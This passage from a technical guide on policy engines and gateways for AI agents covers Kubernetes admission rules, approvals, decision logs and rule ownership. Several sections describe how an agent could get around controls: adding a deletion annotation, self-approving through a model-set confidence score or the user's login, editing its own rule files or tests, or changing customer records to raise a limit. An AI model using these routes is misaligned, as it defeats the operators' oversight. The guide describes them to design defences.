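A gateway's edits to tool calls must also be idempotent. Capping refunds at $499 meets this requirement, but deducting a $10 fee doesn't, because a $400 refund that passes through two gateways with this rule would become $380.

An idempotent edit can still be unsafe if the agent doesn't know about the change. Suppose the agent requests a $600 refund and the gateway silently reduces it to $499 to keep it under the limit. The payment succeeds, and the agent tells the customer to expect $600. If the agent later finds $499 in the order's records, it may refund the missing $101, which is also under the limit. The customer then gets $600, which the rule was meant to prevent.

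The gateway can safely add details that the agent doesn't reason about, such as a tracking number for the log. For amounts, recipients and message text, it is usually better to refuse the call and state what would be acceptable. This requires another call to the model, but the conversation then matches what happened. If the gateway does edit such a field, for example to remove a card number from an email, it should report the change in the tool's result.

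### Exceptions

A rule can be right in general and wrong for a particular case, such as a monitoring program that really needs a privileged container. An exception permits that case and leaves the rule in force for everything else. A good record of one might look like this:

```json
{
  "rule": "no-privileged",
  "namespace": "monitoring",
  "image": "registry.example.com/log-collector@sha256:4f1c...",
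  "reason": "Reads kernel logs on every machine",
  "approved_by": "platform-security",
  "expires": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The first three fields set the scope. The exception identifies the container image by its hash (shortened here), because anyone who can create Pods in the namespace could copy a name or label. The engine should compare the expiry date with the clock on each request, so the exception ends even if everyone has forgotten it. The reason and the approver's name help whoever decides whether to renew it.

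Kyverno stores an exception as a separate object that names the rule and selects the resources to exempt. The object has no dedicated fields for an approver or an expiry date, but teams can record the approver in an annotation (a free-form note on the object) and add a label that makes Kyverno delete the exception on a set date. Gatekeeper's rules can list excluded namespaces, which is simpler but exempts everything in those namespaces.

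An exemption can also depend on an annotation on the object itself. A Kyverno rule in CNCF's article blocks the deletion of two critical databases unless they have the annotation `kyverno.io/allow-delete: "true"`, and the refusal message includes this condition. For a person, adding the annotation is a deliberate step that helps prevent accidents. An agent with permission to edit the database object could read the message, add the annotation and delete the database a few seconds later. Exceptions for agents should therefore be stored where the agent can't write, and the refusal message should direct the agent to a person.

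Exceptions for agents can also be much narrower than those in Kubernetes. A company could permit one refund of up to $700 on order 67890 by the end of the day, instead of exempting the refund tool from the $500 limit.

### Approval as a third outcome

An exception covers a case that somebody foresaw. For other cases, the policy engine can return a third result, besides allow and deny, that sends the call to a person. Kubernetes admission has no such result, since the API server waits at most 30 seconds for a webhook. People usually approve Kubernetes changes earlier, in a pull request. When an agent issues a refund, there is no pull request, so the agent has to pause until a person decides.

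AI SDK's package for Open Policy Agent supports this with three decisions, `allow`, `deny` and `requires-approval`. A refund policy could use all of them:

```rego
package refunds

default decision := {
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "This agent cannot make this payment. Refer the customer to a person."
}

decision := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "process_refund"
  input.args.amount > 0
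  input.args.amount < 500
}

decision := {
  "decision": "requires-approval",
  "reason": "Refund of $500 or more. Check the order and earlier refunds."
} if {
  input.tool.name == "process_refund"
  input.args.amount >= 500
  input.args.amount <= 1000
}
```

Refunds under $500 go through, those from $500 to $1,000 need a person's approval, and the agent can't make larger ones. The `reason` goes to the model after a refusal and to the approver when a call needs approval, so its author should write it for whichever one will receive it. If the policy engine fails, the package refuses the call and gives the model the error message as the reason.

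The package can also require approval for any tool that no rule covers, which is useful when an MCP server adds tools without warning. Another option is to require approval once an agent has made a certain number of changes in one run.

Approval should apply only to the exact call the person examined. If a supervisor approves a $600 refund on order 67890, the software should store those arguments with the approval and refuse to use the approval for $900 or another order. It should also check the rules again just before paying, because somebody may have refunded the order while the agent was waiting. The supervisor should see the actual arguments, since a misled agent could write a persuasive but false summary.

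Agentao has the same three outcomes. Its fixed safety checks run first, so no later rule can override them. For scheduled runs when nobody is available, the operator has to decide in advance which tools the agent may use. If such a run can't finish its task, it ends with a visible error.

One of Agentao's examples lets a support agent reply to a customer without review if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model fills in that argument, so it can authorize its own message by entering 0.9 or higher. A score from separate software would be safer. Jin and colleagues present Agentao as a design and don't measure how well it works.

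### Approval fatigue

Human approval helps only if people consider what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. The high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do examine some requests.

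An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but an employee who approves refunds all day may not be very careful either.

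People who tire of prompts also create permanent exceptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered Python or Node, which can do almost anything on the machine. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

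Those commands were easy to recognize as dangerous. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which is tolerable because the agent can usually continue in another way. Anthropic, which sells the product, reported these figures and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

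Another remedy is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox can make many prompts unnecessary by limiting the damage a command can do, although each new tool needs configuring. Fixed rules can reserve approval for a narrow range of cases. If a company makes 1,000 refunds a day and 20 of them are between $500 and $1,000, a supervisor can review each of those 20. If approval were required from $50, she might face hundreds and start approving them out of habit.

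A company can measure this with the vendor's method, by occasionally sending supervisors a fake refund request that they should clearly reject, with no payment behind it, and counting how many they approve. If they approve most of the fakes, the company should stop relying on their approval and have the gateway refuse refunds of that kind.

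## Decision logs and audits

A company needs to record every decision to be able to count the fake refunds its supervisors approve. It also needs these records when a customer disputes a refund or someone asks why an agent sent a particular email.

An investigator needs three kinds of evidence. A decision log records what the policy engine decided about each request. A scan lists everything that currently breaks a rule, including things that existed before the rule. The investigator also needs evidence of whether the check was running, because an empty log can mean either that nothing happened or that the check was broken.

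If a scan finds a privileged container and the log has no decision about it, the two together don't show why the decision is missing. Somebody may have created the container before the rule existed, started it through the kubelet without going through admission, or submitted it while the webhook was down and failing open.

### Open Policy Agent's log and its masks

When a team switches on decision logging, Open Policy Agent sends a server one entry per decision. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each entry includes the request, the address of the program that sent it, the result, the time, and the revision of each rule bundle used. It also includes a unique `decision_id`, which the engine returns to the caller, so a gateway can store the identifier with a record of what it did in response.

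Requests often contain passwords or personal details. A mask is a Rego rule that removes or replaces such fields before the entry leaves the engine. This one removes the text of emails:

```rego
package system.log

mask contains "/input/args/body" if {
  input.input.tool.name == "send_email"
}
```

The outer `input` is the log entry, and the inner one is the original request. The entry then lists the removed field under `erased`, so a reader knows the email had a body. Replaced values appear under `masked`. Styra's management software for Open Policy Agent includes a mask that removes the contents of Kubernetes Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys.

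The log can be incomplete. Open Policy Agent retries failed uploads, but if a team limits the number of entries per second, it drops the excess. Teams can also write rules that drop entries. An example in the documentation drops the entries for all permitted requests to Kafka, a messaging system. Dropping the entries for permitted calls would be a bad choice for an AI agent, because those are the calls that move money.

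### Kubernetes audit events

Open Policy Agent logs only the requests that reach it. The Kubernetes API server can keep its own log, which also covers reads, even though reads skip admission. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the server can record one event when it receives a request and another when it finishes responding.

Administrators choose how much to record about each kind of request. The `None` level records nothing, `Metadata` records who asked for what and when, `Request` adds the submitted object, and `RequestResponse` adds the reply. The first rule that matches a request sets its level, so rule order matters, unlike in Cedar. Kubernetes' example configuration records Secrets at the `Metadata` level because a fuller record would copy the passwords into the log. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* includes annotations in that level, so the log still keeps the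 notes that log-only admission rules attach to a request.

The API server logs no audit events without an audit configuration. If it sends events to a remote server, it holds up to 10,000 of them in memory by default and drops the overflow. The documentation gives an example load of 100 requests a second with two events per request. At that rate, the buffer would fill about 50 seconds after the remote server stopped responding.

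A stricter setting, `blocking-strict`, makes a request fail if the API server can't log its arrival. A gateway that handles payments should do the same, because a refund that can wait for the policy engine to recover can also wait for logging to recover.

### Scans by Gatekeeper and Kyverno

Gatekeeper checks the cluster's existing objects against its rules every 60 seconds by default. It lists up to 20 violations per rule, because Kubernetes limits the size of an object, but it reports the total separately. A team that fixes the 20 listed Pods should check that total before considering the work finished.

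Kyverno also scans the cluster periodically, but the scan doesn't delete what it finds, even when a rule is set to `Deny`. Kyverno's *Policy Reports* warns that the results describe the cluster's current state, not its history. When somebody deletes an object, its report is deleted too, so the reports won't show a privileged Pod that ran for an hour last week. They also omit requests that Kyverno refused, because those requests never created anything.

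A scan has access to the object but not to the request that created it, so Kyverno can't use a scan to apply a rule about who may create certain Pods. Kyverno requires scanning to be switched off for such rules.

### Showing that the check ran

An empty list of violations can mean that no scan has run. A bug report at Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, describes how the company's product marked a new Gatekeeper rule as compliant before the first scan. The rule's status listed no violations, and the product didn't check whether the status included a scan time.

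Gatekeeper publishes the time of its last completed scan. It also logs the start and end of each scan under a shared identifier, so a start without an end suggests the scan failed partway.

An agent gateway has no regular scan whose timing its operators can monitor, but they can send a test call every few minutes that the gateway must refuse, such as a $1 million refund on an order that doesn't exist. They can then raise an alarm if the refusal doesn't appear in the log. This tests the gateway, the engine and the log together, but it doesn't show that real calls pass through them. To check that, the company can compare the payment system's refunds with the log. A refund with no matching decision either bypassed the gateway or went through while the check or its log was failing.

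### A record of the $600 refund

Suppose the company has activated the rule that lets supervisors refund up to $1,000. A supervisor named Dana asks the agent to refund $600 on order 67890, and the gateway writes this record:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "dec-5512",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:22:07Z",
  "requester": {
    "agent": "support-agent",
    "user": "dana",
    "role": "supervisor"
  },
  "tool": "process_refund",
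  "arguments": {"orderId": "67890", "amount": 600},
  "rule_version": "7864d60d",
  "data_version": "limits-41",
  "result": "allow",
  "reason": "supervisor-refund: amount is within the limit",
  "call_id": "call-90317"
}
```

Each field answers a question that the others can't:

| If this is missing | An investigator can't tell |
|---|---|
| `requester` | Whether a supervisor asked for the refund, or somebody else using the same agent |
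| `arguments` | Which order and amount the gateway approved |
| `rule_version` | What the rule required that day |
| `data_version` | Whether the supervisors' limit was $1,000 at the time or somebody had briefly raised it |
| `result` | Whether the gateway approved the refund, or refused it and failed to stop it |
| `reason` | Whether the supervisor rule permitted it, or another rule that was too broad |
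| `call_id` | Which payment, if any, followed from this decision |

The gateway writes the record before the tool runs, so the record can't show whether the customer was paid. To make that traceable, the gateway creates the `call_id` and passes it to the payment tool, which stores it with the payment. An investigator can then tell whether an approved refund was paid or failed. If the `call_id` of a refused refund appears in the payment records, the gateway didn't enforce its decision.

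Existing formats cover much of this. Open Policy Agent's bundle revisions identify both the rules and the data if both arrive in bundles, and its `trace_id` can link a decision to the payment if the payment tool logs the same trace. Microsoft's draft specification requires the policy's name, the matching rule, the action, the time and a snapshot of the context, but not the rule version or a link to the executed call. An investigator might work out the version from the time, but not reliably, because engines load new rules at slightly different moments.

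Neither format records the tool's schema version, so an investigator reading an old record may not know whether 600 meant dollars or cents.

### Old actions under a new rule

After writing a rule against privileged containers, a team can scan the cluster and replace every Pod that breaks it. But a company can't recall emails its agents have already sent, so a new rule against emailing account numbers to outsiders can only prevent future emails.

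A company can search for an agent's past actions. The mail server may keep copies of sent messages, and the payment system keeps a list of refunds. These searches have the same weakness as Kyverno's scans, because a sent email doesn't show which user the agent was working for or what the agent had read first. To apply a rule that depends on those facts, the company has to replay its decision log, as it would to test a new rule, but this time to look for past harm.

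Replay fails if the log lacks a fact the rule needs. For example, the mask above removes the email text that a rule about account numbers would need to examine. The auditor can't always recover the missing fact afterwards. If a new rule gives Gold customers a higher refund limit, the auditor needs to know who was a Gold customer on the day of the refund, but the customer database may only show who is one now.

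Open Policy Agent can record the results of outside lookups, and of other functions whose output changes between runs, in a field called `nd_builtin_cache`. But when a log entry is too large to upload, the engine drops that field first, so the decisions that relied on the largest lookups are the most likely to become impossible to replay.

Guardrail scores raise a similar problem. The log should keep the score itself, since an updated detector may score the same text differently.

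### What an event history needs

To check a decision made under a stateful rule, an auditor also needs records of the earlier events that the decision depended on. If the gateway refused a second refund on order 12345, the auditor needs the record of the first refund to understand the refusal. AgentCore's rules can take into account at most the previous 24 hours of one session, so an auditor needs the session's history for that period.

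The requirements that InfoQ lists for a Dogwood history each prevent a different fault:

| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Trusted times | A server whose clock is a day slow records a new refund as a day old, and the 24-hour rule misses it |
| Authenticated events | An agent adds an invented approval to the history and then makes the transfer |
| Consistent names | Some events say `orderId` and others `order_id`, so a rule finds only some of the refunds |
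| Durable storage | A restart erases the history, and every spending limit starts again from zero |
| Separation of customers | An approval at one company permits a transfer at another |
| A retention policy | The operator deletes events that a rule still needs, or keeps sensitive ones for years |

Dogwood's authors also tell operators to log the decisions themselves, since a history of events doesn't show which rule applied.

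AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that AgentCore logs every enforcement decision through CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring product. Some details an auditor would want are available only if the customer has enabled traces for the gateway. According to AWS, these include whether the engine evaluated temporal rules for a request and the exact time it used to place the request in sequence. A team should enable traces from the start, because it can't collect them after an incident.

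### Replay in VeriWeave

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system for checking agents' actions that is designed to support replay. Each record contains a hash of the whole rule set, the time of evaluation, and the engine's assessment of any supporting evidence, such as an approved change ticket.

Old decision records can be used for historical replay or re-execution. Historical replay reconstructs a decision using the rules and time that applied to the original request. Re-execution runs the current software on saved inputs. Suppose the company lowered its refund limit from $500 to $300 on December 1. Historical replay of a $400 refund from November should return "allow", and any other answer means that the record or the engine is faulty. Checking the same refund against the December rules should return "deny", but that doesn't show whether the original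 decision was correct.

VeriWeave also makes tampering easier to detect by linking the records in a chain. The hash *h* of record *i* covers both the record *R* and the previous hash:

```
h(i) = SHA256( h(i-1) + R(i) )
```

Here `+` joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the rest of the chain. But an attacker with full control of the store could recalculate every hash from that point on. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the latest hash outside the store or signing the records. A chain also can't detect a record that was false when the gateway wrote it.

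In a test on 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have refused or sent for review. Without the temporal component, which selects the rules that applied at the time, accuracy fell to 91.6% and the system wrongly allowed 6.7% of the cases. The correct answers came from the same kind of rules that VeriWeave enforces, so the high accuracy is unsurprising.

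A second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched their labels on 80%, and all 30 of its errors sent an action to human review that both people would have allowed. Open Policy Agent and Cedar scored the same with equivalent rules. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the labels on 97.3% and, like VeriWeave, allowed nothing it shouldn't have. Historical replay would reproduce VeriWeave's 30 unnecessary reviews, because it only confirms that the system applied its rules consistently.

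The running service also passed all 12 test scenarios and handled 40,040 requests without a failure. None of these tests measured how many real decisions an auditor could reconstruct months later from an imperfect log.

### Privacy and cost

A log that keeps every argument of every call also copies any customer data in those arguments, and the engineers who read the log may not have permission to read the original data.

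Masks can replace a value instead of removing it. A company could replace an email's text with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with the secret key can compute. An investigator who already has a suspicious email could confirm that the agent sent it, but couldn't search old emails for account numbers. An ordinary hash wouldn't protect order numbers well, because anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match. According to Open Policy Agent, masks run on every logged decision, so cryptographic operations can slow the engine down.

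Another compromise is to keep full arguments for a short time, under restricted access, and the rest of each record for longer. If the company kept full arguments for 30 days, it could replay a new rule about email text over only the past month.

The size of a decision log depends mostly on which tools the agents call. A thousand refunds a day at 2 KB each take up less than 1 GB a year. A group of coding agents that makes 100,000 calls a day, each with 50 KB of file contents, would fill about 1.8 TB a year. For those calls, the log could replace the contents with a hash of each file and the ID of the version-control commit that contains it.

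### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 12* of the Act, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't mention rule versions, reasons or links to executed actions.

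The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Setting retention in days may not be enough to comply, because the Kubernetes API server can also limit the number and size of its log files. A busy cluster set to keep 180 days of logs could delete entries much sooner.

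These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them a few days before the first ones were due to start, taking effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

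Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, notes that systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The annex probably covers an agent that screens job applicants but not one that only issues refunds.

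How much a high-risk system must log is open to dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In a hiring system, for example, an ordinary log might show that a manager approved a rejection after two seconds, but not what the approval screen displayed. A saved copy of the screen would help an investigator judge whether the manager had the facts needed to decide.

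## Who owns the rules and who can change them

A decision log can show which version of the refund rule applied to a payment, but not whether the person who wrote that version was allowed to change the rule. In the examples so far, the finance team lowered the refund limit, the fraud team blocked an order, and somebody let supervisors refund up to $1,000. A company has to decide who may make each of these changes and prevent everyone else, including its agents, from making them.

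### Dividing the work

Infrastructure teams commonly split the work three ways. A platform team runs the policy engine, upgrades it and keeps it fast. A security or compliance team states what the rules must achieve. Application teams set some of the rules' parameters and have to change their software when the engine rejects it.

These groups often want different things. In Red Hat's *Automate your security practices and policies on OpenShift with Open Policy Agent*, a consultant reports that customers typically ask how to stop an application team from disrupting the platform with its resource settings or deploying images tagged `latest`. That tag can point to different software from one day to the next. The consultant used to suggest checks in the deployment pipeline, but an application team often controls its own pipeline, so it can remove a check there more easily than one at the API server.

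When admission control blocks a release, who should act depends on the cause. If the release breaks a rule that should apply to it, the application team has to fix the release. If the rule is right in general but wrong for this release, the rule's owner decides whether to grant an exception. If the policy engine didn't respond, the platform team's on-call engineer has to act. Kubernetes counts failed webhook calls separately, and that count can trigger an alert to the engineer.

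The hardest case is a faulty rule that blocks an urgent repair while its owner is asleep. The on-call engineer then needs permission to switch that one rule to log-only mode, and should tell the owner in the morning. Without that permission, she may have to disable the whole webhook.

Rule owners also need to know whom to warn before they enforce a new rule. A sample policy in Kubernetes' *OPA Gatekeeper* (2019) helps by requiring every namespace to have a label that lists a contact.

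### Templates and constraints in Gatekeeper

Gatekeeper splits each rule into two objects that different people can own. A constraint template contains the logic, written in Rego, and declares the parameters that the logic needs. A constraint supplies values for the parameters and selects the objects to check. Here is a template that requires a label:

```yaml
apiVersion: templates.gatekeeper.sh/v1
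kind: ConstraintTemplate
metadata:
  name: requiredlabel
spec:
  crd:
    spec:
      names:
        kind: RequiredLabel
      validation:
        openAPIV3Schema:
          type: object
          properties:
            label:
              type: string
  targets:
  - target: admission.k8s.gatekeeper.sh
    rego: |
      package requiredlabel

      violation[{"msg": msg}] {
        wanted := input.parameters.label
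        not input.review.object.metadata.labels[wanted]
        msg := sprintf("Add the label %v", [wanted])
      }
```

The Rego is in the older syntax, without `if`. Installing the template adds a new type of object, `RequiredLabel`, to the cluster. An administrator who knows no Rego can then write a constraint:

```yaml
apiVersion: constraints.gatekeeper.sh/v1beta1
kind: RequiredLabel
metadata:
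  name: namespaces-need-finance
spec:
  enforcementAction: deny
  match:
    kinds:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      kinds: ["Namespace"]
  parameters:
    label: "finance"
```

A second constraint could use the same template to require the label `hr`. According to Kubernetes, an object must satisfy every constraint that applies to it, so a namespace would then need both labels. This makes it fairly safe to let other teams add constraints, because a new constraint can block work but can't allow anything an existing one blocks.

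Anyone who can edit an existing constraint can stop it from blocking anything. They could set `enforcementAction` to `dryrun` or narrow `match` until the rule applies to nothing. Deleting `label` would have the same effect on this rule, because `wanted` would have no value and the Rego would never find a violation. An application team that needs a different `label` value should therefore propose it in a pull request that the rule's owner approves.

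KodeKloud, a training company, assigns the template to the platform or security team, but outsiders can also write templates. Google Cloud's *Write a custom constraint template* calls writing Rego a specialized skill and mentions templates by software vendors and regulatory experts. It also tells administrators to check that no constraint they want to keep uses a template before they remove it. Whoever owns a template can therefore disable the constraints of every team that relies on it.

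The Rego version of the refund rule has a similar split, because it reads the limit from a separate data file. Engineers can own the rule while the finance team owns the limit. The engineers should still set bounds on the limit, so that a typing error can't turn 500 into 50000.

### When an administrator could delete any rule

Most Kubernetes admission rules are objects in the cluster, so people create, change and delete them through the API server. Until version 1.36, the API server deliberately skipped webhooks and built-in policies for requests that changed admission configuration, so no admission rule could block the deletion of another. Otherwise, a faulty webhook could have blocked every attempt to remove it, and Jetstack couldn't have ended its outage by deleting one.

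The drawback was that anyone with enough permissions could remove a critical rule, by accident or on purpose. Withholding those permissions from ordinary users helps, but it doesn't stop administrators who have every permission. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design proposal for fixing this, considers extending Kubernetes' role-based authorization system with rules that deny permissions, but rejects the idea because it would require a significant redesign. It also rejects relying on deployment tools to restore deleted rules, because the cluster is unprotected until the tool detects the deletion.

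Another weakness of storing rules in the cluster is that the API server can start accepting requests before the rules exist, for example in a new cluster or one that operators are restoring from a backup.

### Admission rules on disk

Kubernetes 1.36 added manifest-based admission control, which lets the API server load admission rules from files on its own machine. Operators configure the server with a directory for each type of admission control. The name of every rule in these files must end in `.static.k8s.io`, and users can't create rules with that ending through the API.

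As Kubernetes describes it, the API server treats the files differently at startup and afterwards:

1. At startup, it reads and validates every file before it accepts requests. If one is invalid, the server doesn't start.
2. While running, it watches the directories for changes, with a check every minute by default in case it misses one. It computes a hash of the files and does nothing if the hash is unchanged.
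3. If the files have changed, it validates the new set. If any part is invalid, it keeps the old rules and logs an error.
4. If the new set is valid, it replaces the old one in a single step, so no request meets a mixture of the two.

Failing at startup is safer than running without rules, but it can turn a small mistake into an outage. If somebody saves an invalid file on a running server, the server keeps using the old rules, perhaps for weeks, and then fails to start at the next routine restart. Operators therefore need an alert on failed reloads.

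A cluster with several API servers needs the same files on each one, and Kubernetes doesn't copy them. Each server publishes a hash of its files, so monitoring software can detect a server whose rules differ.

Rules on disk can also protect the rules in the cluster. This one refuses changes to any admission rule that an administrator has labelled as protected:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
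kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: "keep-protected-rules.static.k8s.io"
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - mutatingwebhookconfigurations
      - validatingwebhookconfigurations
      - mutatingadmissionpolicies
      - mutatingadmissionpolicybindings
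      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      oldObject.metadata.?labels[?"example.com/protected"]
      .orValue("no") != "yes"
    message: "Ask the platform team to change this rule"
```

It also needs a binding in the same set of files. `oldObject` is the rule as stored before the request. If the expression checked the new version instead, a user could remove the label and weaken the rule in one request. The question marks allow for missing fields, and `orValue` treats a rule without the label as unprotected.

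The list of protected types has to be complete. The sample policy in the Kubernetes announcement leaves out mutating policies and their bindings. The documentation's version includes them but doesn't cover Gatekeeper's templates and constraints, so an administrator could leave Gatekeeper's webhook in place and delete everything it enforces, unless another admission rule protects those objects.

### Recovery, and who gains control

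A faulty rule on disk can't lock operators out, because they can correct the file without going through the API. The design proposal's sketch of a ban on privileged containers, for example, would reject most new Pods but still admit a privileged init container. An operator who installed it would have to edit the file, and the API server would load the correction without a restart.

The feature moves final authority over the rules from cluster administrators to whoever controls the API server's machine. This is deliberate. The proposal describes a platform operator who wants to stop cluster administrators from deleting critical rules. On a managed service, the provider controls that machine, so customers can use the feature only if the provider offers it.

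Users can't list these rules through the API, so a developer may have a request refused by a rule she can't look up. The rules also can't read their parameters from objects in the cluster, because they have to work before the cluster's database is available. A rule and its limit therefore can't be separated the way they can for refunds.

Kubernetes traces the feature to a proposal made in April 2020, six years before it shipped. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feature moved from alpha to beta in that version, released on August 26. It is now on by default, according to Kubernetes' *Feature Gates*, but does nothing until an operator supplies files. Version 1.37 is the latest release, and Kubernetes plans to release 1.38 on December 16, 2026. To become stable, the feature needs feedback from at least two production users and two releases of stable use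 in production.

### Four parties with rules for one agent

A cluster usually belongs to one company, but four parties may govern an agent's actions. The model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests. The company that deploys it sets rules at a gateway or in a hook. Each tool's owner checks requests on the tool's server, and the user adds instructions.

Suppose a payment provider caps refunds at $1,000, the company caps them at $500, and a user tells the agent to refund no more than $100. If separate software enforces each limit, the lowest one applies, because a refund has to pass every check. In practice, the user's limit is the weakest, because it exists only as text in the conversation unless the company's software turns it into a rule. Without that rule, an agent that misreads the user's instruction can still refund $300.

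Conflicts become harder to predict when several parties write rules for the same engine. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`, so a central team can safely let others add `forbid` rules. Delegating `permit` rules is riskier, since a single broad one can allow actions that no other `permit` covers.

### A conflict under Microsoft's draft specification

The draft specification from Microsoft, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, lets teams put rules in files named `governance.yaml` at different levels of a folder tree. When an agent acts on something in a folder, the engine collects the files from there up to the top and merges them. A security team might own this rule in the top folder:

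```yaml
rules:
- name: keep-databases
  action: deny
  priority: 50
  condition:
    field: tool_name
    operator: eq
    value: drop_database
```

A development team wants its agent to delete test databases, so it puts this in its own folder, `dev`:

```yaml
rules:
- name: keep-databases
  override: true
  action: allow
  priority: 90
  condition:
    field: tool_name
    operator: eq
    value: drop_database
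```

The engine normally applies the matching rule with the highest priority, which would be the development team's. But the specification makes a denial from a higher folder immutable. The development team's rule would override a denial of the same name, so the engine discards it while merging the files, and the agent can't delete any databases.

This protection is weaker than the word "immutable" suggests, because the development team has other options:

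| What the file in `dev` contains | What happens to a deletion |
|---|---|
| The rule above | Refused, because the engine discards the override |
| The same rule under the name `dev-databases`, without `override` | Allowed, because the engine keeps both rules and priority 90 comes first |
| Only the line `inherit: false` | Allowed, because the engine ignores the top folder and allows actions by default |

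The specification contradicts itself on the renamed rule. Its section on combining policies requires that a denial from any source block the action, which conflicts with the rules on priority. An implementation could reasonably follow either requirement, so a company should test this case before relying on it.

It also offers three other ways to resolve conflicts. "Deny overrides" works like Cedar's `forbid` and would refuse the renamed rule's deletion. "Allow overrides" does the opposite, and "most specific wins" gives a rule for one agent priority over a rule for the whole company. For company-wide prohibitions, "deny overrides" is the only sensible choice of the four. It doesn't help against `inherit: false`, because the engine never loads the denial, so the security team also has to control who can write these files.

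### Agents that act with a user's authority

An agent can use its own account or the user's. If it uses its own, the agent's permissions have to cover everything any of its users might need. A junior employee could then persuade it to do something she isn't allowed to do herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. If the agent uses her account, it can't exceed her permissions, but it gets all of them, including many the task doesn't require. An instruction planted in an email could then get the agent to use any of them.

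It is safer to require that both the user and the agent have permission. The refund rules in Cedar already check the user. If the login token identifies the agent's software in a `client_id` field, as many tokens do, another rule can check the agent:

```
forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  principal.hasTag("client_id") &&
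  principal.getTag("client_id") == "support-agent"
};
```

With this rule, Dana's permission to refund $600 works through the support agent but not through the agent that summarizes her email.

If Dana's agent can use her full authority, it could request her approval for a $900 refund and then grant it. The log would show a supervisor's approval, although no supervisor had considered the refund. The approval page should therefore require a login that the agent doesn't have. The page where managers change refund limits should require one too.

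### Agents that can edit their own rules

Coding agents routinely have permission to change files in a repository, and many companies keep their rules in a repository. When a rule blocks an agent's action, the agent might treat the rule as a bug and fix it, even without a planted instruction or hostile intent. It could also edit the test that would have caught the change.

Microsoft's folder scheme is especially vulnerable if the rules are stored in the project the agent is working on. The agent could create a `governance.yaml` containing `inherit: false`, and the top folder's rules would no longer apply in that folder. The engine would read the new file even without a pull request.

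The design of manifest-based admission control suggests a remedy, which is to keep the means of changing a rule outside the system that the rule governs. For an agent, this means:

- a separate repository for the rules, where the agent's account can propose changes but not approve or merge them
- approval by the rule's owner, through a login that no agent can use
- a signing key for rule bundles that only the build system can reach
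- read-only access to any rule files on the agent's own machine
- no permission to call the policy engine's management interface, where one command can switch a rule to log-only mode

Letting agents propose rule changes is useful because an agent may notice that a rule blocks valid work, and a person can judge its suggestion. The agent's explanation may be persuasive but wrong, so the reviewer should see what the new version would permit that the current one does not. Cedar's analysis can show this.

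An agent that can't edit a rule can still get around it if it can change the facts the rule depends on. Suppose Gold customers have a higher refund limit, and the support agent has a tool that edits customer records. The agent can change a customer to Gold and then issue the larger refund, and both calls pass the policy check. Whoever writes a rule should list the fields it reads and find out which agents can write to them.

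### Depending on outside maintainers

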